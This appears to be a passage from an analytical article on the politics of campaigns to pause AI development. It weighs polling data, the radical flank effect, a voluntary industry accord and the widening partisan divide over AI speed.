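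In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 66% of voters chose mandatory standards over a ban, which shows that such a compromise would be popular but not that mentioning the ban made standards more attractive. Even more voters, 78%, chose standards when the alternative was no regulation, since those who wanted a ban couldn't choose one. A direct test would tell a random half of participants about a proposed pause, then ask everyone whether they support mandatory testing. Lawful campaigners rely on a bold demand, but in the radical flank experiments, radical demands alone did not help moderate groups, so PauseAI US's theory is less certain than the group suggests.

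A strong demand can also make a weak concession look like progress. After a month of talk about pausing AI, a voluntary accord allowed Trump and the companies to say they had acted. Campaigners will have some reason to feel vindicated if the accord leads to binding rules, but if it replaces them, the pressure for a pause may have helped companies avoid regulation.

Critics worry that asking for a pause provokes a backlash. Trump's opposition is weak evidence for this, since he repealed Joe Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, long before the large marches. His voters are split on a pause. In Politico's poll, 44% of them supported one and 40% wanted development to continue, compared with 58% and 28% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris.

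The gap between the parties is more worrying. In June, Democrats and Republicans differed by only about five points on the AI Policy Institute's main safety questions. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Trump's public refusal in September may have widened the gap, or the parties may always have disagreed more about speed than about safety standards. Pollsters would have to repeat the same questions to find out. A treaty needs 67 votes if every senator is present, so a pause would be very hard to turn into American law if it became a Democratic cause.
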